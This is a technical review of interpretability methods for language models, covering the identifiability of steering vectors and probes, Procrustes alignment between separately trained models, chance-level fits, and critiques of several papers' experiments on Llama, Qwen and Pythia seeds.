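If Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect to first order. Since v₀ can have any length, the angle between the two vectors may be large.

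The algebra is correct, but the result applies only if a nonzero v₀ exists. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the network is differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out the trait, and that J has a rank of at least one. These assumptions don't guarantee such a vector. J has one row per vocabulary token and one column per activation coordinate, roughly 50,000 by 4,000 in their illustration, so it can have full rank. In that case, only the zero vector satisfies Jv₀ = 0. They acknowledge this and argue that the effective rank is much lower, meaning that most singular values of J are very small. But a long enough vector along an axis with a small, nonzero singular value will still change the output.

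J also varies from prompt to prompt, and v₀ must be null for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath report an effective rank below 60 for Llama-3.1-8B. If J had rank 60 on every prompt but was sensitive to unrelated directions on each one, about 70 prompts would cover all 4,096 dimensions and leave no common null vector. The directions probably overlap a great deal, which would favour the argument, but nobody has measured the overlap for these models.

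They estimate rank from the variance of the activations, not from J, and concede that they haven't shown that the two agree. The two can differ completely. Suppose a model computes o = h₁ + 10h₂ and h₂ is constant across the prompts. The activations have no variance along h₂, yet the output is ten times as sensitive to h₂ as to h₁.

The linear approximation also omits effects that matter at realistic steering strengths. If o = h₁ + h₂² and h₂ starts at zero, then (0, 1) is a null vector, but adding three times that vector raises the output by 9. J also covers only the next token. Later tokens attend to the steered position, so a vector with no effect on the next token can still influence the rest of the reply.

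### What the steering tests measured

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They generated text with the difference-of-means vector v, and again with v + v⊥, where v⊥ is a random vector perpendicular to v. Cohen's d between the two sets of trait scores, which is the difference between their means divided by the standard deviation, averaged about 0.12 to 0.13. Researchers conventionally treat values below 0.2 as negligible.

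How strongly this supports the claim depends on the length of v, which the paper never gives. The perturbation v⊥ had length 1. If v has length 10, adding v⊥ turns it by 6° and lengthens it by 0.5%, so the two runs used nearly the same vector. If v has length 1, the turn is 45° and the test is much stronger evidence. In an earlier version of the paper, the perturbation was sized so that v + v⊥ would be about as long as v. By Pythagoras' theorem, this is possible only if the perturbation is small compared with v.

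In a separate test that did match the lengths, perpendicular vectors moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as v did, whereas a null vector would hardly have moved them. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that a random vector changes many logits incoherently, without pushing the text towards or away from the trait. This is plausible, but it would make the vectors equivalent only in trait score, not in their effect on the logits.

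The lack of an unsteered baseline is a more serious problem. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, but they include no table of unsteered trait scores to show by how much. These invented scores illustrate why it matters:

| Vector added | If v works and v⊥ is null | If neither does anything |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| v | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| v + v⊥ | 0.59 | 0.40 |
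| v⊥ alone | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The difference between v and v + v⊥ is 0.01 in both columns, so the main test can't distinguish them, but the other rows can. The earlier version reported that v⊥ alone was 95% to 100% as effective as v, and presented this as evidence of equivalence. But under the null-space argument, adding v⊥ alone should do nothing. If "effective" refers to the raw trait score, the ratio is 67% in the middle column and 98% in the right-hand one, so the reported figures look like those of two ineffective vectors. If it refers to the gain over unsteered text, random vectors would have to make text more formal or polite about as well as vectors built for that purpose, which the null space can't explain either.

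Some results also show a clear difference between v and v + v⊥. When Venkatesh and Kurapath repeated the comparison on several kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise would normally make d smaller because it increases the standard deviation in the denominator.

The cosines between their difference-of-means and PCA vectors show only that the two extraction methods compute different things. Showing that the vectors have equivalent effects on the model would require scaling them to the same length, using labels to orient the PCA vectors, and comparing text steered with each vector to unsteered text.

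The weaker claim still holds. Good steering results alone can't establish that a model represents politeness along one particular direction, because a trait score reduces each vector's effect to one number, and many vectors will have the same score. The tests don't establish the stronger claim that most perpendicular changes to a steering vector are undetectable in the output.

### Which uses need a unique direction

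Detection doesn't need one. Two probes are interchangeable if they give the same scores, up to scale and a constant, on the inputs that the monitor will see. The correlation between the scores of probes u and w is

uᵀCw / √((uᵀCu)(wᵀCw)),

where C is the covariance of the activations on those inputs. For the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first example the correlation is 1, although their cosine is 0. A team comparing two detectors should compute it on prompts like those in deployment, because training prompts may not include any that separate the probes. Steering doesn't need a unique vector either, provided the team tests its effects and side effects directly.

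Erasing a concept is more demanding, because Fel and colleagues prove that projecting out a single direction removes all linearly readable information about the concept only if that direction is the pattern. In the example with correlated noise, removing the probe's direction leaves an AUROC of 0.71, while removing the difference of means leaves 0.5. This may partly explain why Shah and colleagues could train accurate new harmfulness probes after removing the old ones. Fel and colleagues also trained image classifiers not to rely on a misleading background, and the results improved steadily as the direction they used moved from the filter towards the pattern.

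A claim that a model represents harm along a particular direction needs evidence that excludes the alternatives. Probe weights are weak evidence because they also depend on whatever else in the activations the probe has to cancel. The difference of means is a better candidate because the prompts, layer and position determine it, and it is usually more repeatable. However, the prompts must also control for properties other than harm. For sparse autoencoders, Fel and colleagues recommend using the decoder's vectors to locate a concept and the encoder's to detect it, so comparing one model's encoder with another's decoder would again confuse a filter with a pattern.

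*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, the null-space paper, concludes in its conference abstract that non-identifiability undermines drift monitoring in deployed systems. That doesn't follow for a monitor that reads activations, because its scores are well defined even if another vector would steer the model equally well. A difference of means is also calculated from activations, not inferred from behaviour. The conclusion is more reasonable for a team that uses the angle between two steering vectors to measure behavioural change, because part of that angle may come from differences in directions that hardly affect the output.

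## Procrustes alignment of two coordinate systems

Two probes from the same model share a coordinate system, but probes from separately trained models do not, because every transformer has infinitely many equivalent versions whose activations differ by a rotation. The usual way to map one model's space onto another's is Procrustes alignment, which finds the orthogonal matrix that best matches the two models' activations on a shared set of inputs, called anchor prompts.

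### Rotating a transformer without changing its output

Transformers normalise the residual stream before each block reads it. The Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides an activation by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Suppose for now that every gain is 1. An orthogonal matrix Q doesn't change the length of x, so

norm(Qx) = Q norm(x).

Now multiply every token embedding by Q. Replace each matrix W_in that reads from the stream by W_inQᵀ, and each matrix W_out that writes to it by QW_out. A block then computes

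QW_out σ(W_inQᵀ norm(Qx)) = QW_out σ(W_in norm(x)),

where σ stands for everything the block does between its two matrices, including attention. This is the block's old output multiplied by Q. Adding it to Qx gives Q times the old sum, so the same relation holds at every layer. Replacing the final output matrix W_U by W_UQᵀ removes the rotation before the model scores the next token. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved this result and used it to compress models.

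Learned gains break the symmetry because they scale each coordinate separately. With gains of 2 and 1, the vector (1, 0) doubles in length, but its 90° rotation (0, 1) does not. Folding the gains into the next matrix fixes this, because replacing W_in with W_in diag(g) makes every gain 1 and leaves the output unchanged. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction whose entries are all equal, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Ashkboos and colleagues move that subtraction into the preceding output matrices. An analyst should therefore read activations from the residual stream before any gains apply, and subtract each activation's mean if the model uses LayerNorm.

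Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the symmetry by randomly rotating all the weights of a 200-million-parameter model that used a version of RMSNorm with a single gain. The loss, about 3.02 nats, changed by much less than it does when the same model is trained from a different random start.

The only exact symmetries of the residual stream are rotations and reflections, combined with one overall scale, which RMSNorm removes. Stretching some directions more than others is not a symmetry, because it changes the lengths of different activations by different factors and the normalisation then divides them by the wrong amounts. A general invertible map can be undone exactly only where a weight matrix multiplies the activations directly, without normalisation first. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) lists further symmetries,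 such as reordering attention heads or neurons, but these do not change the residual stream.

### Why training still favours some coordinates

Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer had extreme values. If no coordinate were special, a large feature would spread over many of them. They also measured the kurtosis across the coordinates of a single activation, which should be 3 if the coordinates are arbitrary. It was far higher, and fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. They ruled out LayerNorm as the cause, found strong evidence against numerical precision, and suspected the optimiser Adam.

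Adam divides the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), Adam's first step is along (1, 1). In rotated coordinates where the gradient lies along one axis, the first step follows that axis, which is (3, 1) in the old coordinates. Plain gradient descent (SGD) moves along (3, 1) in both cases.

Later experiments support the suspicion. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained GPT-2 models and measured a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and about 3 with SGD. Their SGD model also predicted text worst, so poor training could have explained its low kurtosis. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, ruled out this explanation by training a 12-million-parameter model with SGD for about 16 times as many steps, until its loss matched Adam's. The kurtosis was still about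 3, compared with more than 100 for Adam. Kaul and colleagues also rotated the gradients before applying Adam's rule, which eliminated the outliers without making the model worse.

Newer optimisers may weaken the effect. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains that Muon, a variant of which was used to train Kimi K2, rescales a gradient matrix along its singular directions. These directions rotate with the coordinate system, so Muon's update rule doesn't favour any particular axis. But developers typically still use Adam for the embeddings, which write directly to the residual stream.

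Adam's bias toward the coordinate axes does not make coordinates match across models, because its update rule treats all coordinates alike. An outlier can appear at coordinate 17 in one training run and at coordinate 800, with the opposite sign, in another. Outliers still affect a map fitted by least squares, which gives the most weight to the largest values.

Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation in its own model, the obvious remedy, can make it impossible to align two models that differ only by a rotation. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 4 and 1. After a 45° rotation, both variances are 2.5 and the correlation is 0.6. If the analyst standardises each version separately, the correlations remain 0 and 0.6, so no rotation can match the two versions. Dividing each model's activations by a single number avoids this problem. An analyst can also check whether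 the result holds after removing the few largest principal components from both models' activations.

### The Procrustes solution

Let A and B hold the two models' activations, with one row for each of n anchor prompts and the same prompt in the same row. Subtract the mean of each column. The orthogonal Procrustes problem, which the psychologist Peter Schönemann solved in general form in 1966, is to find the orthogonal R that minimises

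‖AR − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(RᵀAᵀB),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries and tr is the sum of the diagonal. Only the last term depends on R. Take the SVD AᵀB = UΣVᵀ and write Z = VᵀRᵀU. Then

tr(RᵀAᵀB) = tr(ZΣ) = Σᵢ zᵢᵢσᵢ.

Z is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1 and the sum is at most Σσᵢ. It reaches that value when Z is the identity, which gives

R = UVᵀ.

A direction v in the first model, written as a row, becomes vR in the second.

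Here is a case in two dimensions with four anchors, after centring:

| Anchor | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

Multiplying out gives

AᵀB = [0, 8; −2, 0],

with singular values 8 and 2. Taking U as the identity makes Vᵀ = [0, 1; −1, 0], so R = [0, 1; −1, 0], a quarter turn. It maps every anchor exactly. Suppose harm lies along (0.6, 0.8) in the first model and (−0.8, 0.6) in the second. Their cosine in raw coordinates is 0, but R maps the first vector to (−0.8, 0.6), so the cosine after alignment is 1.

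The standard measure of fit is the Procrustes similarity,

r = Σσᵢ / (‖A‖‖B‖),

which is 1 for a perfect match up to rotation and scale. In the example it is 10/10 = 1. Centring is essential to this measure. If each model's mean activation accounts for 90% of the total squared length, a rotation that only lines up the two means already gives a similarity of about 0.9, even if the analyst pairs the prompts at random.

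Whether a rotation can align two models also depends on how the analyst condenses each prompt into one activation. Taking the last token or averaging over tokens preserves a rotation between the models, but taking the largest value of each coordinate over the tokens does not, because the result depends on the choice of coordinates. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) used such maxima to handle models that split text into different tokens, so a rotation could only be approximate in that setting.

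### Reflections, scale and models of different width

UVᵀ may include a reflection. There is no reason to exclude reflections here, because the proof for transformers holds for any orthogonal Q. Some fields do exclude them, because a molecule and its mirror image, for example, are different objects. Forcing a rotation when the best fit is a reflection lowers Σσᵢ by twice the smallest singular value, which is usually negligible in thousands of dimensions and is zero when some direction has no shared variance.

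*Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences* credits Schönemann and Carroll (1970) with adding a scale factor to the alignment. The factor that minimises ‖sAR − B‖² is s = Σσᵢ/‖A‖², and R stays the same. The scale matters when a probe keeps a fixed threshold, but the fitted factor shrinks when the match is poor. Mapping A to B and back multiplies lengths by r², where r = Σσᵢ/(‖A‖‖B‖), so at r = 0.7 the round trip roughly halves them. The ratio ‖B‖/‖A‖ does not shrink with a poor match, so it is safer for carrying over a threshold.

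If the first model has width p and the second a greater width q, the same formula gives a p × q matrix with RRᵀ = I. It maps the narrower space into the wider one without changing lengths or angles. Mapping back with Rᵀ loses information, because the image of the narrower space has only p dimensions. For a unit direction w in the wider model, ‖wRᵀ‖² is the share of its squared length inside that image. If the share is 0.25, no direction from the narrower model, once mapped by R, can have a cosine above 0.5 with w.

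### Where the map is poorly determined

An error in AᵀB turns R most in planes where both models' shared variance is small. If E is a small error, written in the coordinates of U and V, it turns R in the plane of axes i and j by an angle of about

(Eᵢⱼ − Eⱼᵢ) / (σᵢ + σⱼ) radians.

In the four-anchor example, an error of 0.5 in one entry is divided by the sum of the singular values, 8 + 2, so R turns by about 3°. If the singular values were 0.4 and 0.1, the same error would turn R by 45°. The stability of a PCA axis depends instead on the difference between eigenvalues. R is therefore stable when two singular values are equal, as long as they are large, even though the individual principal axes are then free to rotate.

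When there are fewer anchors than dimensions, part of R is undetermined. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, had this problem when they aligned languages within a single model. They fitted R on 750 factual claims in English and a second language, in models with at least 3,072 dimensions. The directions outside the span of those claims contained at most 1.7% of a new activation, and choosing a different solution for R in those directions changed AUROC by less than 0.001.

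This is reassuring for their goal of improving the model's verdicts, but a comparison of directions can be much more sensitive. Suppose half the squared length of a harm direction lies outside the anchors' span in each model. After alignment, the part inside the span can contribute a stable amount to the cosine, while the part outside can contribute anything from −0.5 to +0.5, depending on the software. An analyst should therefore report how much of each direction lies inside the span, along with the cosine.

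### Rotations and freer linear maps

An unrestricted linear map can use any matrix T in place of R, and an affine map also adds a constant vector. When both sets of activations are centred, fitting either map gives the same T.

| Map | Formula | Differences between models that it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation and shift | (a − μ_A)R + μ_B | orientation, mean |
| Linear | aT | orientation, stretching, angles between directions |
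| Affine | aT + c | orientation, mean, stretching, angles between directions |

The last column matters for safety comparisons because a difference that the map removes cannot appear in the result. Suppose the directions for harmfulness and rudeness are perpendicular in one model but only 10° apart in another, which represents them as nearly the same property. A linear map can send both directions exactly to their counterparts, giving each a cosine of 1. A rotation keeps them 90° apart, so it cannot match both. If it splits the error evenly, each direction lands 40° from its counterpart, and the cosines of 0.77 show that the models differ.

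A less constrained map may still be better for transferring a probe when the aim is to recover a score rather than to show that two models have the same geometry. But the analyst must then transform probe weights and mean differences by separate rules, as with any invertible change of coordinates.

Ahmad and colleagues compared an orthogonal map with an unconstrained one. Their method shifts and rotates activations at up to three layers, so that a claim in Arabic, for example, produces activations more like those of its English version. Across eight models and eight languages, it closed 75% of the average gap in AUROC between English and the other languages. For Arabic in Llama-3B, AUROC rose from 0.523 to 0.841. An unconstrained map fitted on the same pairs did worse than leaving the model alone, and Ahmad and colleagues conclude that their method works because of the orthogonality constraint.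 Overfitting would be a simpler explanation, because with 750 pairs and at least 3,072 dimensions an unconstrained map can match every training pair exactly. A fairer comparison would penalize large weights in the unconstrained map or fit it on many more pairs.

Puri and colleagues used far more data, with 500,000 text sequences for fitting and another 500,000 for testing, to map several models to a labelled set of sparse-autoencoder features. Procrustes alignment still beat linear regression at finding and steering concepts, so the advantage of rotation is not limited to small samples.

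### How well unrelated data can fit

A close fit on the anchors proves little by itself. If there are no more anchors than dimensions, and the activations are in general position, some linear map T satisfies AT = B exactly for any B, even a matrix of random numbers.

A rotation can't match arbitrary data exactly, but its chance fit is also substantial. Suppose A and B contain independent standard normal numbers and n is much larger than d. Each entry of AᵀB is a sum of n unrelated products, so it has mean zero and standard deviation √n. The singular values of a d × d matrix of independent standard normal numbers average 8/(3π) × √d, or about 0.85√d. The sum Σσᵢ is therefore about d × 0.85√(nd), while ‖A‖‖B‖ is about nd. Dividing gives

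r ≈ 0.85 √(d/n).

At n = 10d the chance level is 0.27. Lowering it to 0.1 for a model of width 4,096 takes about 295,000 anchors. Using many tokens from each text reaches that number quickly, but neighbouring tokens are strongly correlated, so they are equivalent to far fewer independent anchors.

The table gives approximate values for unrelated normal data with d = 4,096. Negative percentages mean the map predicts worse than the mean activation would.

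| Anchors | Procrustes similarity on fitted anchors | Variance explained by a linear map, fitted anchors | Variance explained by a linear map, new anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 | above 0.97 | 100% | −11% |
| 40,960 | 0.27 | 10% | −11% |
| 409,600 | 0.08 | 1% | −1% |

The first row shows that restricting the map to a rotation does not prevent overfitting when anchors are scarce. In so many dimensions, 410 random vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another and nearly equal in length, so a rotation can map any such set almost exactly onto any other. On new anchors, the Procrustes similarity under the fitted rotation would be close to zero in every row.

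Real activations have very uneven variances, so the formula gives only a rough idea of the chance level in a particular experiment. Shuffling estimates that level directly.

### Rotating to a target in psychology

Psychologists faced this problem when comparing factors from different groups of people. The name comes from *The procrustes program* (Hurley and Cattell, 1962), which presented a computer program for rotating factors towards a hypothesised structure. In Greek myth, Procrustes was a bandit who made his victims fit his bed by stretching them or cutting off their limbs.

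Rotating one set of factors towards another produces some agreement even when no real correspondence exists. John Nesselroade and Paul Baltes published an early test of this problem in 1970, using factor matching on random data. *On the Madness in His Method* (McArdle, 1984) lists Nesselroade and Schönemann, who developed the standard Procrustes solution, among the students at Raymond Cattell's Illinois laboratory in the 1960s.

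Researchers in the field now judge agreement by Tucker's congruence coefficient, the cosine similarity between two columns of loadings. *The Main Dimensions of Sport Personality Traits* uses a cut-off of 0.75 after Procrustes rotation, citing a simulation that put the limit of plausible sampling error at 0.73 and a comparison with 1,000 randomly generated coefficients that put it at about 0.75. *On Great Ape Personality Structure*, a reply in a dispute about chimpanzee personality, counts 0.85 to 0.94 as fair similarity and 0.95 or more as equality. It also defends orthogonal rotation as a protection against overfitting.

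These cut-offs don't carry over to activations, because the congruence expected by chance depends on the number of items and factors. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* also warns that good overall agreement can hide large differences in individual items, which does apply to activations. Suppose two models are identical except that the second reverses the harm axis, which accounts for 1% of the variance in each. Their similarity under a map that doesn't reverse this axis is still 0.98. A high overall fit is therefore no evidence that any particular safety direction matches.

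### Choosing anchors that can test a sign

To guard against overfitting, the analyst fits R on some anchor prompts and computes the similarity on held-out ones, keeping near-duplicates on the same side of the split. Ahmad and colleagues kept all eight language versions of each claim on the same side, since otherwise a claim tested in Polish could have been used for fitting in German.

To estimate the chance level, the analyst shuffles the pairings by randomly reordering the rows of B, refits R, and repeats this many times. Shuffling preserves each model's means and variances, so any remaining fit comes from the flexibility of the map. The analyst should also test the shuffled maps on the final task, such as carrying over a probe, because a badly matched map may still improve a score. All eight models in the language study passed a control of this kind. If the anchors include distinct groups,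 such as computer code and news, shuffling within each group tests whether the map matches individual prompts or just the groups.

Neither testing on new prompts nor shuffling the pairs prevents circularity. Suppose an analyst tests whether two models have the same harm direction, but fits R on the same labelled harmful and harmless prompts that define the harm directions. Harm is then the main source of variation in both sets of activations, so R maps one harm direction onto the other regardless of how the models represent harm. The match will hold on new harmful and harmless prompts and disappear when the pairs are shuffled, so both checks appear to succeed.

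The two-dimensional example shows the difference. The first model's harm direction is (0.6, 0.8), and its four anchors are neutral prompts.

| | Same sign | Reversed sign |
|---|---|---|
| Harm direction in the second model | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Cosine in raw coordinates | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine after a map fitted on neutral anchors | 1 | −1 |
| Cosine after a map fitted on harmful and harmless prompts | 1 | 1 |

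The cosine could have been negative with neutral anchors, so a positive value is evidence that harm has the same orientation relative to everything else the models represent. With labelled anchors, the last row is always 1.

Even a small share of harmful and harmless prompts among the anchors can hide a reversal of the harm axis. Suppose these labelled prompts lie at +2 and −2 on that axis, while neutral prompts vary along it with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each labelled prompt then contributes 4 in magnitude to the relevant entry of AᵀB, and each neutral prompt contributes 0.25 on average. If the second model reverses harm but represents neutral text as before, the two contributions have opposite signs, and the fitted map flips once labelled prompts make up about 6% of the anchors.

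By this standard, the language experiment can't show that truth has the same orientation in Arabic and English. The fit used no labels, but its anchors were true and false claims, and each pair had the same truth value in both languages. This doesn't count against using the map to improve verdicts on other claims.

Removing the concept from the anchors can make the sign of the map on that concept's axis uncertain. Neutral prompts, for example, may hardly vary along the harm axis, which makes σ small there. If they don't vary along it at all, a map that reverses the axis fits exactly as well as one that doesn't, so the sign is as arbitrary as that of a principal component. The best anchors are therefore broad and varied texts that the analyst did not select or label by the concept. Refitting R on resampled anchors shows how often the sign changes.

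Control concepts can also test the map. If it sends the directions for tense, sentiment and formality to their counterparts with the correct sign, a reversed harm direction is less likely to result from a bad fit. A single sign agrees by chance half the time, so one agreement with a tiny cosine is weak evidence, but ten independent concepts would all agree by chance with probability 1/1,024. The anchors should vary about as much along the control directions as along the harm direction, because a map can be accurate for directions where the anchors vary a lot and still be unreliable for one where they vary little.

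## Comparing independently trained models

Two separately trained models have no common coordinates, so comparing their directions requires either a map between their spaces or a quantity that doesn't depend on the coordinates.

### What equal outputs imply

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, asked what two models must have in common internally if they always give the same output probabilities. They write a language model as two functions. The embedding f(x) is the final-layer vector for a text x, and the unembedding g(y) is the vector for a possible next token y. The probability of y is

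p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Adding the same vector to every g(y) leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between unembeddings matter. If g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀) for some reference token y₀, the products f(x)·g₀(y) determine every probability.

The simplest result needs what Marconato and colleagues call the diversity condition. The embeddings f(x) must span all d dimensions, and so must the vectors g₀(y). If a model that meets this condition has the same outputs as another model of the same width, some invertible matrix M satisfies

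f(x) = M f̃(x) and g₀(y) = (M⁻¹)ᵀ g̃₀(y),

where the tilde marks the second model. This is a known result. The new theorem drops both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal width. Two models then have equal outputs exactly when compatible invertible linear maps relate the parts of their embeddings and unembeddings that contribute to the products. Those parts must have the same dimension in both models, but the rest of each embedding can be anything.

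Suppose a model has three-dimensional embeddings, and its unembedding differences all lie in the plane of the first two coordinates. The third coordinate then has no effect on the output. It could still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones perfectly, while another model with identical outputs could have random numbers in that coordinate. A harm probe that relies on such a coordinate has no guaranteed counterpart in the other model.

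The guarantee is stronger for properties that affect the output. For example, the question "Is the text written in English?" can be appended to a text. If the part of the resulting embedding that determines the choice between "yes" and "no" is always a linear function, plus a constant, of the embedding of the text alone, a linear probe on the text's embedding can reproduce the model's own probabilities for the two answers. Marconato and colleagues prove that if this linear relationship holds in one model, it holds in every model with the same outputs, provided the relevant directions lie in the parts that contribute to the products, which the diversity condition ensures.

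The probe's weights still differ between the models. Since

w·f(x) = w·M f̃(x) = (Mᵀw)·f̃(x),

a probe w in the first model corresponds to Mᵀw in the second. If M is a quarter turn in a plane containing w, the two vectors have a cosine of 0. If M = −I, every embedding and unembedding changes sign, the outputs stay the same, and the cosine is −1. A harm direction in a separately trained model therefore can't be reversed in any absolute sense. It can only be reversed relative to something else in that model, such as its directions for other concepts. M can also stretch the space, so equal outputs don't guarantee that harm and rudeness are the same angle apart in both models.

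Real models meet the theorem's assumptions only approximately. Marconato and colleagues point out that two trained models would have equal outputs if both matched the data distribution exactly, but models of fixed width may be unable to do so. The formula also gives every text a positive probability, so an exact match is impossible if some texts never occur. Nearly equal outputs constrain the models much less, because a direction that hardly affects the logits can change a great deal without visibly changing the outputs. The theorem also requires a common vocabulary and covers only the final layer, while most safety probes read earlier ones.

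Trained models seem more alike than the theorem requires. Researchers often see parallel structure when they plot the top principal components of embeddings, as Marks and Tegmark did for truth. If the unconstrained part of the embedding varied a lot, it would dominate those plots. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may happen to hold, or that the architecture and training algorithm favour some of the equivalent solutions. How closely separately trained models match therefore has to be tested by experiment.

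### Nine seeds of one small model

McCann compared nine versions of Pythia-70m, each trained from a different random seed. Pythia-70m is a small language model with six layers and a width of 512. The test used sparse autoencoders, in which an encoder computes the strengths of 4,096 features and a decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of 4,096 dictionary vectors weighted by those strengths. McCann trained an autoencoder on one version and applied it to the others, before and after a Procrustes rotation.

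The table gives the range of averages over seven positions in the residual stream. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the mean activation. The firing correlation measures whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models.

| Measure | Raw activations | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Mean firing correlation | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
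| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

The negative values show that an autoencoder can do worse than a trivial baseline on another seed's raw activations. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the recovery, because the activations came from 65,536 tokens, 128 times the model's width.

However, the explained variance exaggerates how well the features match. McCann also studied a toy transformer with 104,000 parameters that checks bracket sequences. Its autoencoder reconstructed random Gaussian vectors with matching mean and covariance at 94% to 98% explained variance. Activations from other seeds reached 97.6% to 99.0% after rotation. McCann uses the Gaussian figure to show how badly raw transfer fails, but it also shows that an autoencoder can score well on data that contains none of the model's features. A rotation that only aligned the main axes of variation could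 therefore produce most of the recovery.

The firing correlations test the features more directly, and even a correlation of 0.44 means only 19% shared variance. McCann attributes the shortfall to a remaining difference between the models that no rotation can remove. A team that wanted to carry over a single "deception" feature would need to check that feature individually, because it could fail to transfer even when overall reconstruction is good.

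Models with similar outputs can also differ in how much they depend on each component. McCann measured how much the toy model's loss rose when each of ten components was replaced by its average output. The effects in one seed correlated with those in the others at only 0.52 to 0.69, although the seeds' outputs were nearly the same and McCann had first aligned their weights.

### Whether the rotation is random

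McCann makes the stronger claim that the rotation R between two seeds looks like a uniformly random draw from all rotations. In a post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asked readers to scrutinise this claim in particular.

One piece of evidence is the distance between R and the identity matrix. Because R is orthogonal,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr R.

A random rotation has a trace close to zero, so the distance should be about √(2d), or 32.00 at a width of 512. The measured mean was 31.99. This rules out a large set of shared coordinates, but it tests only the trace, which is also zero for many structured matrices.

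The other main piece of evidence is the distribution of R's eigenvalues, which lie on a circle in the complex plane. A random rotation's eigenvalues are spread almost evenly around the circle, and so were R's. A statistical test found no difference (p = 1.000). But a matrix that only shifts every coordinate by one place would also pass, because its eigenvalues are perfectly evenly spaced. McCann rules out pure reorderings of the coordinates with a separate test, in which the closest reordering was only 7% nearer to R than the identity was. R could still have other kinds of structure that none of these tests would detect.

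Noise could also make R look random. The eigenvalue test counts every dimension equally, however little the activations vary along it. Suppose 50 dimensions contain nearly all the variation that the two models share. Noise then determines R in the other 462, which supply about 90% of the eigenvalues, so the spectrum looks random whatever R does in the 50. The distance test rules out the models using the same coordinates for those 50 dimensions, because the distance would then be about 30.4. It doesn't rule out an orderly relation between two different sets of coordinates. Fitting R separately on two halves of the texts would show which parts are reproducible.

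The failure on raw activations shows that a frozen probe or a raw cosine can't be used across seeds without a map, so whether R is uniformly random matters little for monitoring.

### Steering vectors labelled "inverted"

If two seeds differ by a random rotation, the cosine between any vector v and its rotated version has an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√512 = 0.044. Steering another seed by adding v should therefore have no systematic effect on the concept, and should not reverse it, since that would take a cosine near −1.

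McCann nevertheless describes transfer between the Pythia seeds as "inverted". Using 20 sentences per class, McCann built three difference-of-means vectors from layer 3 of one seed, for sentiment, a bias between names and the size of numbers. McCann then added each vector to the original seed and to the others, and measured the change in the output distribution with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence was 1.8 to 10 times as large in the other seeds.

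KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction, so it can't show whether positive sentiment became negative. A simpler possible explanation for the larger values is that the vector lies along an axis where activations often vary in its own model, but points in an arbitrary direction in another seed, where a push of the same length is more unusual. Adding a random vector of the same length to the original seed would test this.

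The toy model shows no clear reversal either. With one vector, a small dose had no effect in the original seed but lowered accuracy by 0.183 in others. *Features of SAEs are universal* describes this as an effect of opposite sign, but the original effect was zero and so had no sign to reverse. Showing an inversion would require scoring the steered text for the concept itself and finding that the score moves in the opposite direction.

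McCann recommends rotating a steering vector by R before using it on another model, but reports no experiment that does so. The post lists this use of a rotated vector among the predictions that could prove the account wrong.

### Dictionary vectors that match too well

One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the rest. At the intermediate layers, at least 99% of one seed's dictionary vectors had a counterpart in another seed's dictionary with a cosine above 0.5. The best matches had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 in raw coordinates, without any rotation.

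If the second model's activations are a rotated version of the first's, its dictionary vectors should be rotated too. For comparison, a vector's best match among 4,096 random vectors in 512 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.16. A decoder must rebuild its own model's activations, so a random rotation should affect it as much as the encoder. This conflicts with McCann's explanation that the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated frame.

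A shared starting point for the autoencoders could explain the match. Many training scripts fix the random seed, which would give every autoencoder the same 4,096 starting vectors. If two trained vectors had each turned only about 16° from the same starting vector (a cosine of 0.96), and had otherwise moved independently, their cosine with each other would be 0.96² = 0.92. Such small turns are plausible because the training set had only 65,536 tokens, or 16 per feature. Building and labelling such dictionaries usually takes billions of tokens, according to Puri and colleagues.

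McCann doesn't report how the autoencoders were initialised, so this remains a conjecture. Retraining them from different starting weights would be an easy test. If the average best match fell to about 0.16, the original figure would have come from the initialisation, not the models.

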